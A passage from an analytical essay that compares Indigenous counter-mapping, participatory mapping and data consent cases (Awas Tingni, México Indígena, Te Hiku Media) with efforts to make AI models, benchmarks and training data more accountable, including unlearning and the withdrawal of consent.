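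The village's own suits in Nicaragua failed. In 1997 two regional councillors persuaded the country's Supreme Court to declare the concession unconstitutional, but only because the full regional council hadn't approved it, and the council later gave its approval. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights took up the village's complaint and brought it before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which had never heard a case on Indigenous land rights.

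Nicaragua disputed the maps. An archaeologist it had hired objected that Macdonald relied on oral accounts without comparing them with archaeological evidence. The head of the land-titling office testified that one map showed a claim of about 50,000 hectares, but that the national mapping institute got a completely different area when it digitised the same information. The government put the claim at about 150,000 hectares and called that irrational for a village of some 600 people. The judges noted these objections but admitted the maps as evidence.

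The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the village in 2001. It found that Nicaragua had violated the community's rights to property and judicial protection by licensing logging on its land without consulting it (Cultural Survival, *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Rules in Favor of Nicaraguan Indians*). The judges held that possession under customary practice was enough to entitle a community to official recognition. They also found that Nicaragua had no effective procedure for titling such land and ordered the state to create one.

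The judges did not decide where Awas Tingni's land ended, so they did not have to settle the argument about its area. The maps and Macdonald's study helped show that people were using forest that the state had treated as national land. A map with a doubtful outer edge could still be good evidence of that use.

A judge in Sarawak, a Malaysian state on Borneo, relied on a community map more directly. Majid Cooke quotes the judge's finding that the objections did not affect the accuracy of a survey made with the help of longhouse residents. The judge accepted that the plaintiffs and their ancestors had farmed, fished, hunted and gathered in the mapped area. In 2005 an appeal court reversed the decision for lack of evidence that they had occupied the disputed part, although it agreed that customary rights existed in law.

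### What a fixed line does to shared land

Awas Tingni waited another seven years for its title. Three Miskito villages founded by a resettlement project in the early 1970s had mapped areas that overlapped with its claim. A 2002 law required communities to resolve such overlaps before they could apply for title. The regional council eventually imposed a compromise line that left Awas Tingni with two separate pieces of land. The state issued the title in December 2008, but Wainwright and Bryan found a widespread feeling in the village that its rights were less secure than ever.

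They saw something similar in Belize, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that two Maya villages had property rights to the land they had customarily used. New boundary conflicts broke out between neighbouring villages soon afterwards. Maya people had long shared land and social life across village lines, but many now expected each village to mark its boundary. The campaign had also changed. Its leaders had once drawn their authority from mass meetings, but the lawsuit took up their time and moved their work to offices in the regional capital. As a result, the ruling drew little reaction in the villages it was supposed to help.

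Wainwright and Bryan's deeper objection is that, to win in court, a community has to present itself as the owner of land inside the state's territory and ask the state to protect its title. A group that disputes the state's authority over the region can't do so in the same case. *Counter-Mapping*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, collects related criticisms, including that the software was built around Western private property and that mapping projects tend to overlook women and children. Wainwright and Bryan noticed the same omission in their own work, where the maps mainly showed places men farmed, hunted and cut timber.

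Their evidence is better on boundaries than on property. They describe particular disputes that grew after people drew boundaries, though the rival villages in Nicaragua had existed for decades and would probably have come into conflict with Awas Tingni over the forest eventually. They also report that the courts' language changed from "territory" to "property" and fear that this will lead to the privatisation of common land, but they don't describe a case in which it had.

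Peluso foresaw much of this. She worried that maps would freeze customs that had always adapted to markets and migration, and would turn a right to harvest certain trees into a right to exclude people from an area. She proposed mapping the outer boundary and a few broad kinds of land use, but leaving out individual claims so that villagers could go on settling those among themselves. She also expected people to redraw their maps. That may be optimistic where a court or registry has accepted one version, because everyone who gains from the accepted boundaries then has a reason to defend them. Tilley (2020), in *The Impulse is Cartographic*, returns to Indonesia 25 years after Peluso and puts more weight on the limits and pitfalls of counter-mapping.

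The best reply to these criticisms is that officials who treat untitled land as empty tend to override unmapped claims without considering them. Officials gave away more than half of the village in Kayan Mentarang without visiting it. Nicaragua told the court that it had licensed logging only in a "corridor" of national land between titled communities, and that no community had disputed it. Peluso concludes that there "almost seems to be no choice", and Wainwright and Bryan also say that geographers who support Indigenous rights can't simply refuse to make maps.

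Awas Tingni's neighbours also gained from its case. According to Acosta (2026), in *Challenges for the protection of Nicaragua's indigenous environmental defenders*, the state titled 23 Indigenous territories between 2005 and 2011 while carrying out the ruling. But a title protects land only if the government is willing to enforce it. The Indian Law Resource Center's *Indigenous Communities in Nicaragua Devastated by Ongoing Land Invasions* says that Nicaragua encouraged settlers to move in by stopping titling in 2014. Acosta, a lawyer who works for Indigenous communities, writes that armed settlers have invaded their territories and that the government has ignored the Inter-American system's rulings for at least five years. Both Acosta and the Center are advocates for the communities, but they describe a failure of enforcement that a better map couldn't have prevented.

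### Using a map's authority while questioning it

Counter-mapping depends on people trusting maps, but critical cartographers have argued for decades against trusting them too much. Shelton (2022), in *Situated Mapping*, finds this tension throughout the field. Some mapmakers follow the philosopher Donna Haraway, who called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick", and draw strange or personal maps that expose it. Others follow the geographer Elvin Wyly, whose "strategic positivism" means using the authority that maps and statistics already have to pursue justice. The Cedar Grove Institute, for example, needed courts to trust its maps when it used mapping software in a series of successful lawsuits, including one over the failure of Zanesville, Ohio, to extend water and sewer services to Black residents.

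Shelton thinks one map can do both jobs, and tests the idea on vacant properties in Louisville, Kentucky. In June 2019 the city listed 7,351 vacant or abandoned properties, 57% of them in the poor and mostly Black West End, so an ordinary dot map makes vacancy look like the West End's problem. The city's data also gave each owner's address. When Shelton mapped those addresses, the dots spread across Louisville, which shifted the question from what was wrong with the neighbourhood to who was leaving its buildings empty.

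The second map is technically as conventional as the first, since it plots addresses from the same city records. Shelton accepts the data but challenges the choice of which column to map. The tension is therefore smaller than it first appears, because a mapmaker can consistently claim authority for the measured positions and still argue that the usual emphasis misleads people.

Huntley and Aizman's *Mapping Up* shifts the argument from the map to the relationship between the mapmaker and the people mapped. It draws on the anthropologist Laura Nader, who in 1972 urged her colleagues to "study up", for instance by investigating banks and landlords as well as the poor. Huntley and Aizman argue that critical cartographers have tended to assume that the mapmaker is the stronger party. But a tenant who maps landlords is usually the weaker one, even when the map itself is ordinary.

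Landlords are hard to map because many own each building through a separate company. Tools such as Who Owns What in New York and Evictorbook in California use machine learning and network analysis to link companies that share an owner. "Land-Grab Universities", by High Country News, similarly traces land that the United States took from Indigenous tribes to the universities whose endowments that land funded under an 1862 law. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Huntley works, students and staff have used the project to demand that the institute acknowledge its share.

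People who map the powerful can still depend on them. JustFix, the charity behind Who Owns What, has taken money from Google and from banks including Wells Fargo and Capital One. Evictorbook runs on Amazon's servers. Three volunteers built a similar tool near Boston without such backing, and they stopped developing it in 2021.

### Audits that look at the company

Huntley and Aizman mention researchers who have proposed the same change of direction for AI. Chelsea Barabas and co-authors argued in 2020 that people who study fairness in algorithms should study up, and Milagros Miceli and colleagues asked in 2022 why researchers talk about bias when they mean power. By this standard, many audits of language models are incomplete. An audit such as *The silicon gaze* shows how a model ranks places but gives little information about who made the choices behind the ranking.

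The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in 2023, comes closer to mapping up. It scores developers on what they disclose about matters such as training data, the people who label it and how customers use the model. The first edition gave ten companies an average of 37 points out of 100. The average rose to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and fell to about 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions may explain part of the fall, so the averages aren't directly comparable.

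The rise in 2024 suggests that companies will reveal more when someone asks them systematically and publishes the result. Unlike the landlord maps, though, the index depends on their cooperation. A landlord's companies have to appear in public property records, but no comparable register lists the filters, rating guidelines and licensed datasets behind a model. An AI company can therefore keep these secret if it accepts a low score.

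### Models and datasets from outside the big companies

A more ambitious response is to train another model. Latam-GPT, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence launched in February 2026 with partners across Latin America, was a reply to models trained mostly on text from elsewhere. AFP put its budget at $550,000. That is too little to train a large model from scratch, so the developers started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had released for others to adapt, and trained it further on text from the region. Starting from someone else's work saves a great deal of money, but it means inheriting many of their choices. The mapping team in Kayan Mentarang made the same trade-off when it laid village claims over the government's topographic sheets.

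This does allow an unusually clean test. A researcher could ask Latam-GPT and the unmodified Llama 3.1 the same questions about Latin American places and history. Any consistent difference in their answers would have to come from the text or post-training that the Chilean team and its partners added.

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre took the expensive route of training a model from scratch. Apertus, released in September 2025, learned from about 15 trillion word fragments in more than 1,000 languages, with roughly 40% of the text not in English. The institutions published the model, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. This is valuable even if Apertus's answers are no better than those of commercial models, because someone who wanted to know why it gave Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea could search the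 text it had learned from. That is impossible with most commercial models.

A regional model may not give a regional view. In Kim and Kim's study, the Japanese model's answers did not clearly favor Japan. Countries within a region also disagree. Bolivia and Chile have argued since the nineteenth century over Bolivia's lost coast, and a model for all of Latin America needs a default answer on that just as an American one does. Its developers could easily replace an American default with the views of the countries that publish the most.

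Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, has concentrated on datasets that any developer can use. One of them, MasakhaNER, is a collection of news text in which speakers of each language marked the names of people, places and organisations. The first version covered ten languages and the second, in 2022, covered 20. The researchers used it to test how well programs find names in a language for which they have had no labelled examples. Training a program on the most suitable other language instead of English, the common choice, improved the results by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale that combines missed names and false alarms. This is firmer evidence than a general complaint about bias, because developers can see what to change and how much they can expect to gain.

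### Tests written by people who know the place

Test scores guide development, so whoever writes a widely used test influences many models. In *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh and colleagues examined MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that is one of the most common tests. They judged that 28% of the questions they sampled required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of those that required knowledge of geography, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. If such a test is translated into Yoruba, its geography questions will still mostly be about those two regions.

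*INCLUDE* (Romanou et al., 2024) draws on 197,243 locally written questions from exams in 44 languages, including school, university and professional exams such as those for driving licences. The people who wrote its questions about regional law or history expected local people to know the answers.

One drawback of local authorship is that governments set or approve many exams. A school exam in India and one in Pakistan will very probably have different official answers about Kashmir, and a model that matched both answer keys would have learned to give each country its own government's claim. Ko's test on Taiwan had the same problem, because Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament. Local tests are therefore most useful for facts that residents know and outsiders get wrong, such as which office issues a permit. For contested questions, the answer key would have to accept answers that state who makes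 each claim.

Among these rivals, a test set probably offers the most influence for the money. It needs people to write and check questions but hardly any computing, and every developer can use the same one. But developers don't have to use it, and if they train on its questions, scores will rise without the models getting any better at answering other questions about the place.

### Is Grokipedia a counter-map?

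Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by its model Grok, on 27 October 2025. Musk had long accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and there is some evidence for the complaint. A 2024 study by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that Wikipedia articles tended to mention right-of-centre American public figures somewhat more negatively than left-of-centre ones. The difference may partly reflect what those people did or how the press covered them, but it is a fair reason to try writing a different encyclopaedia.

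Grokipedia fits the usual definition of a counter-map fairly well. Its owner, Elon Musk, set out to contest Wikipedia, a dominant reference work, and used much of Wikipedia's own material. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared the two and found much of Grokipedia highly derivative of Wikipedia. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from the originals than other articles did. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors class as unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of citations to Infowars, a conspiracy site, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum that few people on any side would defend as a reference. Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with quality ratings from outside scholars. This second comparison matters because Musk's supporters could object that using lists drawn up by Wikipedia's editors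 assumes what they dispute.

Grokipedia differs from the village maps on Huntley and Aizman's question of who is mapping whom. Elon Musk, one of the world's richest men, set it up as a rival to Wikipedia, which volunteers write and a charity runs. He owns the model that writes Grokipedia's articles and a social network on which to promote them. He already had more ways of being heard than almost anyone, while the villagers of Kayan Mentarang had no other way to get their claim in front of the ministry.

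An owner's wealth or power doesn't determine whether a reference work is accurate. Wikipedia is powerful too, and a rival might catch real errors in it. But "counter-map" sounds like praise for an underdog, and anyone who can afford to compete with an established source can claim the word. Readers learn more by asking what they would ask of an official map, such as whether they can check its sources and whether the people it describes helped write it. Wikipedia's readers can edit most articles and see who changed what, while Grokipedia's readers can suggest edits, which Grok accepts or rejects.

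### Where a rival gets its hearing

The rivals depend on different people to take them seriously, and those people have different reasons to do so.

| Rival | What its makers need most | Who has to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-map | Villagers' time, survey equipment and often lawyers | A judge or a ministry |
| Regional model | Text, computing and money for regular updates | Companies and public bodies that would deploy it |
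| Dataset | Speakers who can label text | Developers who might train on it |
| Local test set | People who can write and check questions | Developers who might report their scores |
| Audit of a developer | Records, or the developer's cooperation | Customers, journalists and regulators |

A court is slow, but it forces the stronger party to respond. Once Awas Tingni's case reached the judges, Nicaragua had to send witnesses and explain what it thought was wrong with Macdonald's study, and it received a reasoned decision. But when someone releases a rival model, the leading developers can ignore it. Most of their users will never hear of it, since people tend to use the assistant that comes with their phone or their employer's software.

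A rival source can reach those users through retrieval, without their having to switch. In January 2026 The Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, on subjects that included Iranian institutions and a British historian. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources. Users who receive such answers have not chosen Grokipedia, and some may not notice the citation. An Indigenous organisation's website could reach people the same way, but it would compete for a place in the results with Grokipedia, which launched with about 885,000 articles.

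Pressure on a company's customers sometimes works better than winning a ruling. The Lubicon Cree of Canada won a ruling from a United Nations committee in 1990. Wainwright and Bryan quote the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who thought that whatever the Lubicon had gained since then was arguably due to an international boycott of the company logging their land.

The customer with the most leverage over an AI supplier is often a public body. An education ministry buying an AI tutor could require the supplier to reach a certain score on a local test set or lose the contract. The supplier would then have to deal with the test, much as Nicaragua had to deal with the map. This would work well for a country that big developers neglect, but less well for a minority there if the ministry also chose the questions, as the forestry department in Kalimantan had chosen the maps.

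## Participation, consent and the choice not to be mapped

A minority with no say over the questions in a ministry's test could ask for a seat on the committee that writes them. Geographers have offered communities something similar since the late 1960s through participatory mapping, in which the people who live in a place help decide what goes on the map and how. Their role can range from running the project to answering a surveyor's questions. Chapin, Lamb and Threlkeld (2005), in *Mapping Indigenous Lands*, complain that people have used the word "participatory" so loosely that it is now almost meaningless.

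### Who decides at each step

Who makes the decisions is a better guide than the label. Somebody chooses the question a map should answer, gathers the data, draws the map and owns the result, and somebody may later want to withdraw it.

Local people usually have the most influence during data gathering, because only they know the names of the streams and who hunts where. They often have less say over the research question, because the funding applicants had to state a purpose before the first village meeting.

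Outsiders tend to regain control of the mapping when the drawing starts, as Peluso expected they would in Kalimantan. Chapin and colleagues found that the computers were controlled by outsiders and usually stayed outside the villages, many of which had no electricity. *Participatory mapping for good change* adds that the medium, whether the ground, paper or a computer, affects who takes part. Anyone with a stick can correct a map drawn in the dirt, but such maps were of little use in legal battles with the state. Villagers therefore often lose control of a map at the step that makes it persuasive to officials.

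Giving a community its own computers solves this problem only while there is money to run them. Foreigners set up a small mapping laboratory for an Indigenous association in Guyana, but it soon fell into disuse for lack of funds. In Peru, a database of Indigenous communities passed from an Indigenous federation to a non-Indigenous institute in 1998. Tribes in the United States and Canada have done better, because many have income from government, oil, timber or casinos.

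A project can use outside methods without being under outside control. Between 1990 and 2000, a Canadian project studied how pollution in the Great Lakes affected Aboriginal people, and several participants complained that it contained too much Western science. A reviewer found that First Nations had asked for some of that science themselves, because they wanted results they could use to lobby government and industry.

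### Detroit, where a teenager changed the question

In the 1960s, William Bunge, a white geographer, wanted to study poor Black neighbourhoods in Detroit and asked Gwendolyn Warren to be his link to the residents. She led the Infernos, a group of young Black people who had organised pickets and a school boycott. She was 18 when she and Bunge founded the Detroit Geographical Expedition and Institute. Detroitography's *21 Homes of Gwendolyn Warren, Detroit* (2014) notes that she strongly opposed the geographers at first. Zwer's *Gwendolyn Warren, Detroit and the Geography* (2021) reports that she disliked the way Bunge disparaged other white people and imagined he was street-smart.

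Warren agreed to cooperate after the 1967 riots, and she changed the project's purpose. She told the geographers that the problem was young Black people's lack of access to education. The expedition therefore also became an institute, which trained more than 500 people in applied geography and let those who did well move on to a public university course. Warren ran the institute and Bunge did the research while they trained his replacement.

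Residents also wrote and drew some of the results. The Osher Map Library's *The Detroit Geographical Expedition and Institute* credits Warren with the third discussion paper, on the geography of Detroit's children. One of its maps shows the 21 houses she lived in as a child, some infested with rats. A housing inspector who found the rats would not have known that one child had lived in all of these houses.

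*The Detroit Geographical Expedition and Institute Then and Now* (Antipode, 2017) recounts that in 1971 Bob Colenutt, then at Syracuse University, helped with a later Detroit project on the same theme, in the Trumbull community near Wayne State University. Thatcher reproduces a map from the project that shows where displaced households had gone, and notes that a recent map of San Francisco evictions closely resembles it.

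The institute was vulnerable because it depended on the university. In 1970 administrators, who were themselves Black, moved to exclude the institute's students, who paid no tuition and whose education seemed unorthodox. Opponents called Warren a puppet of white leftists, and she left to study law. Zwer writes that the students could not turn their training into a professional advantage, although Warren believed it had changed them deeply. The Detroit case is good evidence that residents can decide what to study and make the maps, but much weaker evidence that doing so improved their housing or schools.

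### Two Zapotec villages and the US Army

The México Indígena project followed the rules of participation more closely than Detroit did, but it ended in accusations of theft. Peter Herlihy, a geographer at the University of Kansas, led it from 2005 as the first of the American Geographical Society's Bowman Expeditions. He wanted to know how PROCEDE, a Mexican programme that surveys and certifies land, was affecting Indigenous communities. His main funder was the Foreign Military Studies Office, a US Army research centre in Kansas. Evergreen State College's *Geographic Controversy over the Bowman Expeditions / México Indígena* also lists a weapons company, Radiance Technologies, among those involved.

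Herlihy's team asked each community's assembly for permission. If the assembly agreed, it elected local investigators, whom the project paid. The investigators plotted trails, streams, boundaries and place names with the students and professors, and other residents reviewed the drafts. The team mapped nine communities in the Huasteca region and two Zapotec villages in the mountains of Oaxaca, San Miguel Tiltepec and San Juan Yagila.

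In January 2009 UNOSJO, a union of local organisations in Oaxaca, accused the geographers of "geopiracy". *Zapotec Indigenous People in Mexico Demand Transparency from U.S. Scholar* (Araujo, 2009) includes its press release. UNOSJO wrote that Herlihy had failed to mention the Army's funding, even when its members asked him what the data would be used for. It also complained that the team had published the maps on an English-only website before the villages received them, and had built a database linking people's names to their plots. Its most serious charge was that the data would go to the Human Terrain System, an Army programme that placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan.

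Herlihy denied all this in *AGS Bowman Expedition México Indígena Ethics*. He wrote that the project had no connection with the Human Terrain System, that he alone had chosen the topic and regions, and that nobody outside the team had received personal data. He said he had told every assembly about the funding, with slides where there was electricity and aloud where there wasn't. Many assemblies had turned him down, perhaps for that reason. Someone from the Army office had also spoken at the first workshop, but that was in the Huasteca, so it doesn't show what the villagers in Oaxaca heard.

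He also described a four-hour assembly in Tiltepec in December 2008, at which UNOSJO's director made the accusations in person. Herlihy offered to take the village's map off the website and destroy every copy. By his account, the head of the assembly thanked the team, asked it to continue, and reprimanded UNOSJO for waiting two years to object.

Three months later, San Miguel Tiltepec's officials took the opposite position in *To the general public* (2009). They wrote that the researchers had never told them about the Army's funding or about giving the Army their data. They also wrote that the village had not asked for the study and that the researchers had designed the method to collect what interested the researchers themselves. They demanded the return of the information, proof that all copies had been destroyed, and a public apology. Mychalejko (2009) reports that the maps were still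 online a month later. In *U.S. army's geo-piracy in Oaxacan communities condemned*, Valdivieso (2011) reports that officials from Yagila and neighbouring communities also declared that year that the team had concealed the Army's role.

UNOSJO's press release included no document to support its claim of a link with the Human Terrain System, and the American Geographical Society's rules forbade its researchers to work inside military units. The complaint about consent is stronger because officials in both Oaxacan villages made it. Herlihy was probably right when he wrote that no community had complained, but complaints came later. Signed minutes naming the Army, with a copy left in each village, could have settled the question of consent.

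Even full disclosure would have left the villages with a poor choice between a public map and no map. The American Geographical Society's *Developing Guidelines for Ethical Conduct of Foreign Field Research* requires any results that leave the research team to be freely available to everyone, including US government agencies. The rule guards against secret research, but it also meant that a village couldn't show its finished map to the Mexican land registry without making it available to the US Army.

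A village's consent doesn't cover its neighbours. Tiltepec's leaders used their map to examine what they considered an error in the boundary with Santa María Josaa, whose residents had no vote in Tiltepec's assembly. Two communities that had dropped out of the project, Yagavila and Zoogochi, signed the 2011 declaration along with Yagila.

Herlihy's best argument is that Indigenous people are better off appearing on maps they helped to make than being left off other people's maps, which show their land as empty. He reports that villagers used the maps to lower their property taxes, plan ecotourism and choose conservation areas. His critics did not identify a comparable harm that had already happened, but that is only weak reassurance, because villagers might never find out how an army used a map. Tulalip News' *Double-Edged Sword* reports that Denis Wood, who had analysed the North Carolina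 highway map, concluded from research in Oaxaca that states and armies turn participatory mapping to their own purposes.

### How a map exposes a place

Thatcher notes that a map can help Indigenous people secure their land but also make it visible to looters. ITC, a Dutch institute that trains mapmakers, warns that participatory maps may include resources that people want to hide from outsiders. Amaterra (2019) mentions sacred sites, medicinal plants and hunting grounds.

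The time it takes to find a sensitive place often protects it. If a village publishes the position of a rare medicinal plant to within ten metres, a collector has to search about 300 square metres. If the village reveals only which five-kilometre square the plant grows in, the collector has to search 25 million square metres, about 80,000 times as much. Withholding the exact position doesn't hinder residents who can walk to the plant from memory.

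A land claim rarely needs such precision. The 1976 study in which Inuit hunters marked the land they had used helped establish the "map biography" method. Researchers overlay the individual hunters' maps to find the outer limit of the community's land. According to a description quoted by Chapin and colleagues, the method records where people hunted caribou but not where they killed them. A community could submit the outline to a court and keep the individual maps private. Much of the Canadian research is closed to the public, and mappers in countries with weak courts are even more reluctant to publish.

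Keeping everything secret has drawbacks too. In *Practical ethics for PGIS practitioners, facilitators, technology intermediaries and researchers*, Rambaldi, Chambers and colleagues cite a two-year study of mapping projects in Asia, which found that communities without maps are disadvantaged as governments increasingly define rights in terms of boundaries on the ground.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a model

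AI developers also have to choose a question, gather data and turn it into a product. In the best-known attempt to involve the public, Anthropic worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, in 2023. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model used to compare and improve its own answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, the two organisations asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write another one. They chose participants to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region.

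Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per participant, so a typical participant voted on only 3% of the statements.

Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. To find statements with broad support, the researchers scored each one by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agree. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 40% of another scores 0.36, while one supported by 65% of both has the same average support but scores 0.42. This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes the subjects on which people disagree most. Statements that ranked the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, were left out of the constitution.

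About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a stereotype test, including age, race and disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics and had similar political leanings. The tests did not measure whether the participants would have recognised their wishes in the model's answers.

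The participants had real influence over the content of the principles but very little over anything else. The researchers set the question, limited participation to Americans, removed statements they considered irrelevant or unworkable, merged similar ones, and reworded the rest for training. Anthropic owned the model and decided what to do with it. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding a disability rights principle from the project to the constitution it actually used.

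In August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to questions on which people's values differ. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where participants disagreed with the document, OpenAI's staff decided whether to change it, and they adopted some changes but not others. The Collective Intelligence Project runs repeated surveys called Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people across dozens of countries. Developers can read the results but don't have to act on them.

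### How much participants decide

These projects fit a wider pattern. In 2023 Fernando Delgado and co-authors reviewed published AI projects that described themselves as participatory, and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people about a system whose purpose the designers had already settled. Participants rarely decided what to build, or whether to build it. Lara Groves and co-authors interviewed people in commercial AI laboratories the same year and found that few laboratories made much use of participatory methods. Interviewees mentioned cost, a lack of incentives, and the difficulty of consulting people about a general-purpose model with no specific application.

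That last difficulty is serious. Warren could tell Bunge what was wrong with his question because they were both talking about Detroit. A chatbot may answer a question about Detroit in one conversation and about Oaxaca in the next, so no group of a practical size can represent everyone it describes. A deployer with a narrower product has less excuse for not consulting the people it affects. A city that plans to score its streets with AI, for example, could let residents vote on whether to do so before asking them what a safe street looks like.

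Consultation still has some value, because a developer may learn something from it, as Anthropic apparently did about disability. But Chapin and colleagues quote a warning that officials on development projects hold meetings, gather local input and write reports, then carry on planning from the top. The warning applies to AI consultation too. One simple check is to list what participants asked for, what changed as a result, and who had the power to refuse. OpenAI's account of the changes it had and hadn't adopted provides part of that list.

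### Māori speech and the CARE principles

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of every step in building its speech recogniser. It had decades of recordings of elders speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it held a competition in which community groups read sentences aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku's own engineers used these recordings to train the recogniser, which Te Hiku later reported was 92% accurate.

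Companies wanted to buy the recordings, but Te Hiku refused to sell. It describes itself as the data's guardian, not its owner, and its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the data needs permission, and the use has to benefit Māori. Te Hiku relied on free software and Nvidia chips, but the suppliers gained no claim to the data.

The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, take a similar approach. They stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are meant to complement the FAIR principles, which scientists follow to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR is about whether other people can use the data, and CARE adds the questions of who gains and who can refuse. The American Geographical Society's rule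 on open results shows why both matter, because it made the villages' maps accessible but gave the villages no authority over who used them.

CARE has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and "collective benefit" leaves open who speaks for the collective. In Tiltepec, an assembly's leader reportedly praised the map in December, and the village's officials condemned it in March. A developer who wanted to follow CARE would have to ask which body can give consent, how long it lasts, and what happens if a new assembly reverses the decision.

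### Staying out, and being described anyway

Te Hiku could withhold its own recordings, but it couldn't stop other companies from training models on te reo Māori they found elsewhere. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI's paper lists 1,381 of those hours as Māori. The true amount may be smaller, because the researchers found that most of the audio labelled as Welsh for translation was English that their software had misidentified. Te Hiku's staff objected that OpenAI had used the language without asking the people it belonged to, and feared that outsiders would sell it back to them.

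Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, would call this "AI colonialism", his term for how AI development repeats colonial patterns of extraction and domination. The term fits the complaint that a company took speech from a small community and kept the profits and control. It helps less in deciding what Te Hiku should do next, because a refusal would not remove audio that is already on the web.

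Refusal works best for knowledge that outsiders can't get elsewhere. If only a village's residents know where a sacred spring is, a model can't learn its location unless one of them reveals it. For a language that people broadcast, or a town that tourists write about, refusing to take part mostly changes who supplies the description. A developer will use the tourists' pages, or the model will guess from very little text, as GPT-4o-mini apparently did about Western Sahara's musicians.

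Many communities will want to share some things and withhold others, which is easier with a map than with a model. A mapmaker can put hunting grounds on a separate layer and restrict who can see it. A model trained on the whole map doesn't keep the layers separate. Its developer can train it to refuse questions about the hunting grounds, but someone may still get an answer by rewording the question.

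Retrieval is a better way to share selectively. The community can keep its records on its own server and let a chatbot look up the ones it has approved, such as the correct names of villages and the office to contact about visits. The community can also correct a record the same day or cut off access. The chatbot's operator might still save copies or use them in training, so the community's agreement with the operator has to forbid both. The community also needs enough money to maintain a server, and a lack of money closed the mapping laboratory in Guyana.

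### Can consent be withdrawn after training?

Herlihy's offer to destroy Tiltepec's map was generous but would have been hard to carry out completely, because the map had been on a public website where anyone could have copied it. This also made the village's demand for proof hard to meet, since nobody can prove that no copy exists.

When someone withdraws data from an AI project, the developer can delete the original files and leave them out of the next model. Removing the data from the existing model is harder. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and each document slightly affects many of them, so the developer can't simply delete an entry for Tiltepec. The only sure way to remove the data's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model.

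Lucas Bourtoule and co-authors proposed a method in 2021 that reduces retraining. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate small model on each, and combines their answers. If there are 20 parts and the withdrawn data is all in one of them, the developer has to retrain only a twentieth of the system. The method helps much less if the data is scattered. With 100 documents spread at random over 20 parts, the expected share of parts that contain at least one of them is 1 − (19/20)¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so almost everything needs retraining. Each community's data would therefore have to be kept together from the beginning. Dividing the data also tends to make the system less capable, because no single model learns from all of it.

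Other researchers try to make a trained model forget information, usually by training it further until it stops giving the unwanted answers. This can hide the information without removing it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and co-authors tested several such methods and found that models still retained about 21% of what they were supposed to have forgotten. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. This compression largely undid the small adjustments that had made the models forget.

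Regulators have sometimes ordered a more drastic remedy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts and the face recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. Such an order gives a company a strong reason to ask for consent first. But if one village objects to a general model that millions of people use, a regulator is much less likely to order its deletion.

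The law also tends to protect individuals more than communities. Under the European Union's data protection law, a person can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data, though this doesn't make earlier use unlawful. The names of a village's streams aren't personal data in the usual sense, so the law gives Tiltepec's assembly little to rely on. A contract can provide that protection if the community has enough bargaining power to get one.

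FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, makes such a contract easier to carry out. The owner of a dataset trains an extra module on its own computers, starting from a shared public model, and hands over only the module. The operator can then add it to the larger system or remove it without retraining the rest. A broadcaster like Te Hiku could lend a module for a year and require the operator to remove it afterwards. But if the operator published the module, other people could keep their copies, just as anyone who had downloaded Tiltepec's map could keep it.

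## How a wrong or contested answer gets corrected

People who can't remove their words from a trained model can still object when a chatbot gives a wrong answer about them. An objection is more likely to lead to a correction if the person can see what the answer is based on and if someone is required to reply. Chartmakers have long worked on both problems because ships can run aground when a chart is wrong.

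### What a sailor can check on a chart

Many British Admiralty charts have a small diagram that divides the sea into zones according to the quality of the surveys behind them. This helps a captain choose a route in a way that a general warning about errors would not. In the best zone, a charted depth should be right to within half a metre plus 1% of the depth. Three grades lower, the allowance is two metres plus 5%. Where the chart gives 20 metres, the real depth could therefore be as little as 19.3 metres in the first zone and 17 in the second. The captain of a ship that needs 18 metres of water can cross the first but should keep out of the second.

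The UK Hydrographic Office publishes nautical charts and issues numbered corrections to them every week. A navigator makes each change and writes its number in the margin, so the next person to use the chart can see which corrections it includes. A sailor who finds an uncharted rock can report it on a standard form, and the office decides whether to issue a correction.

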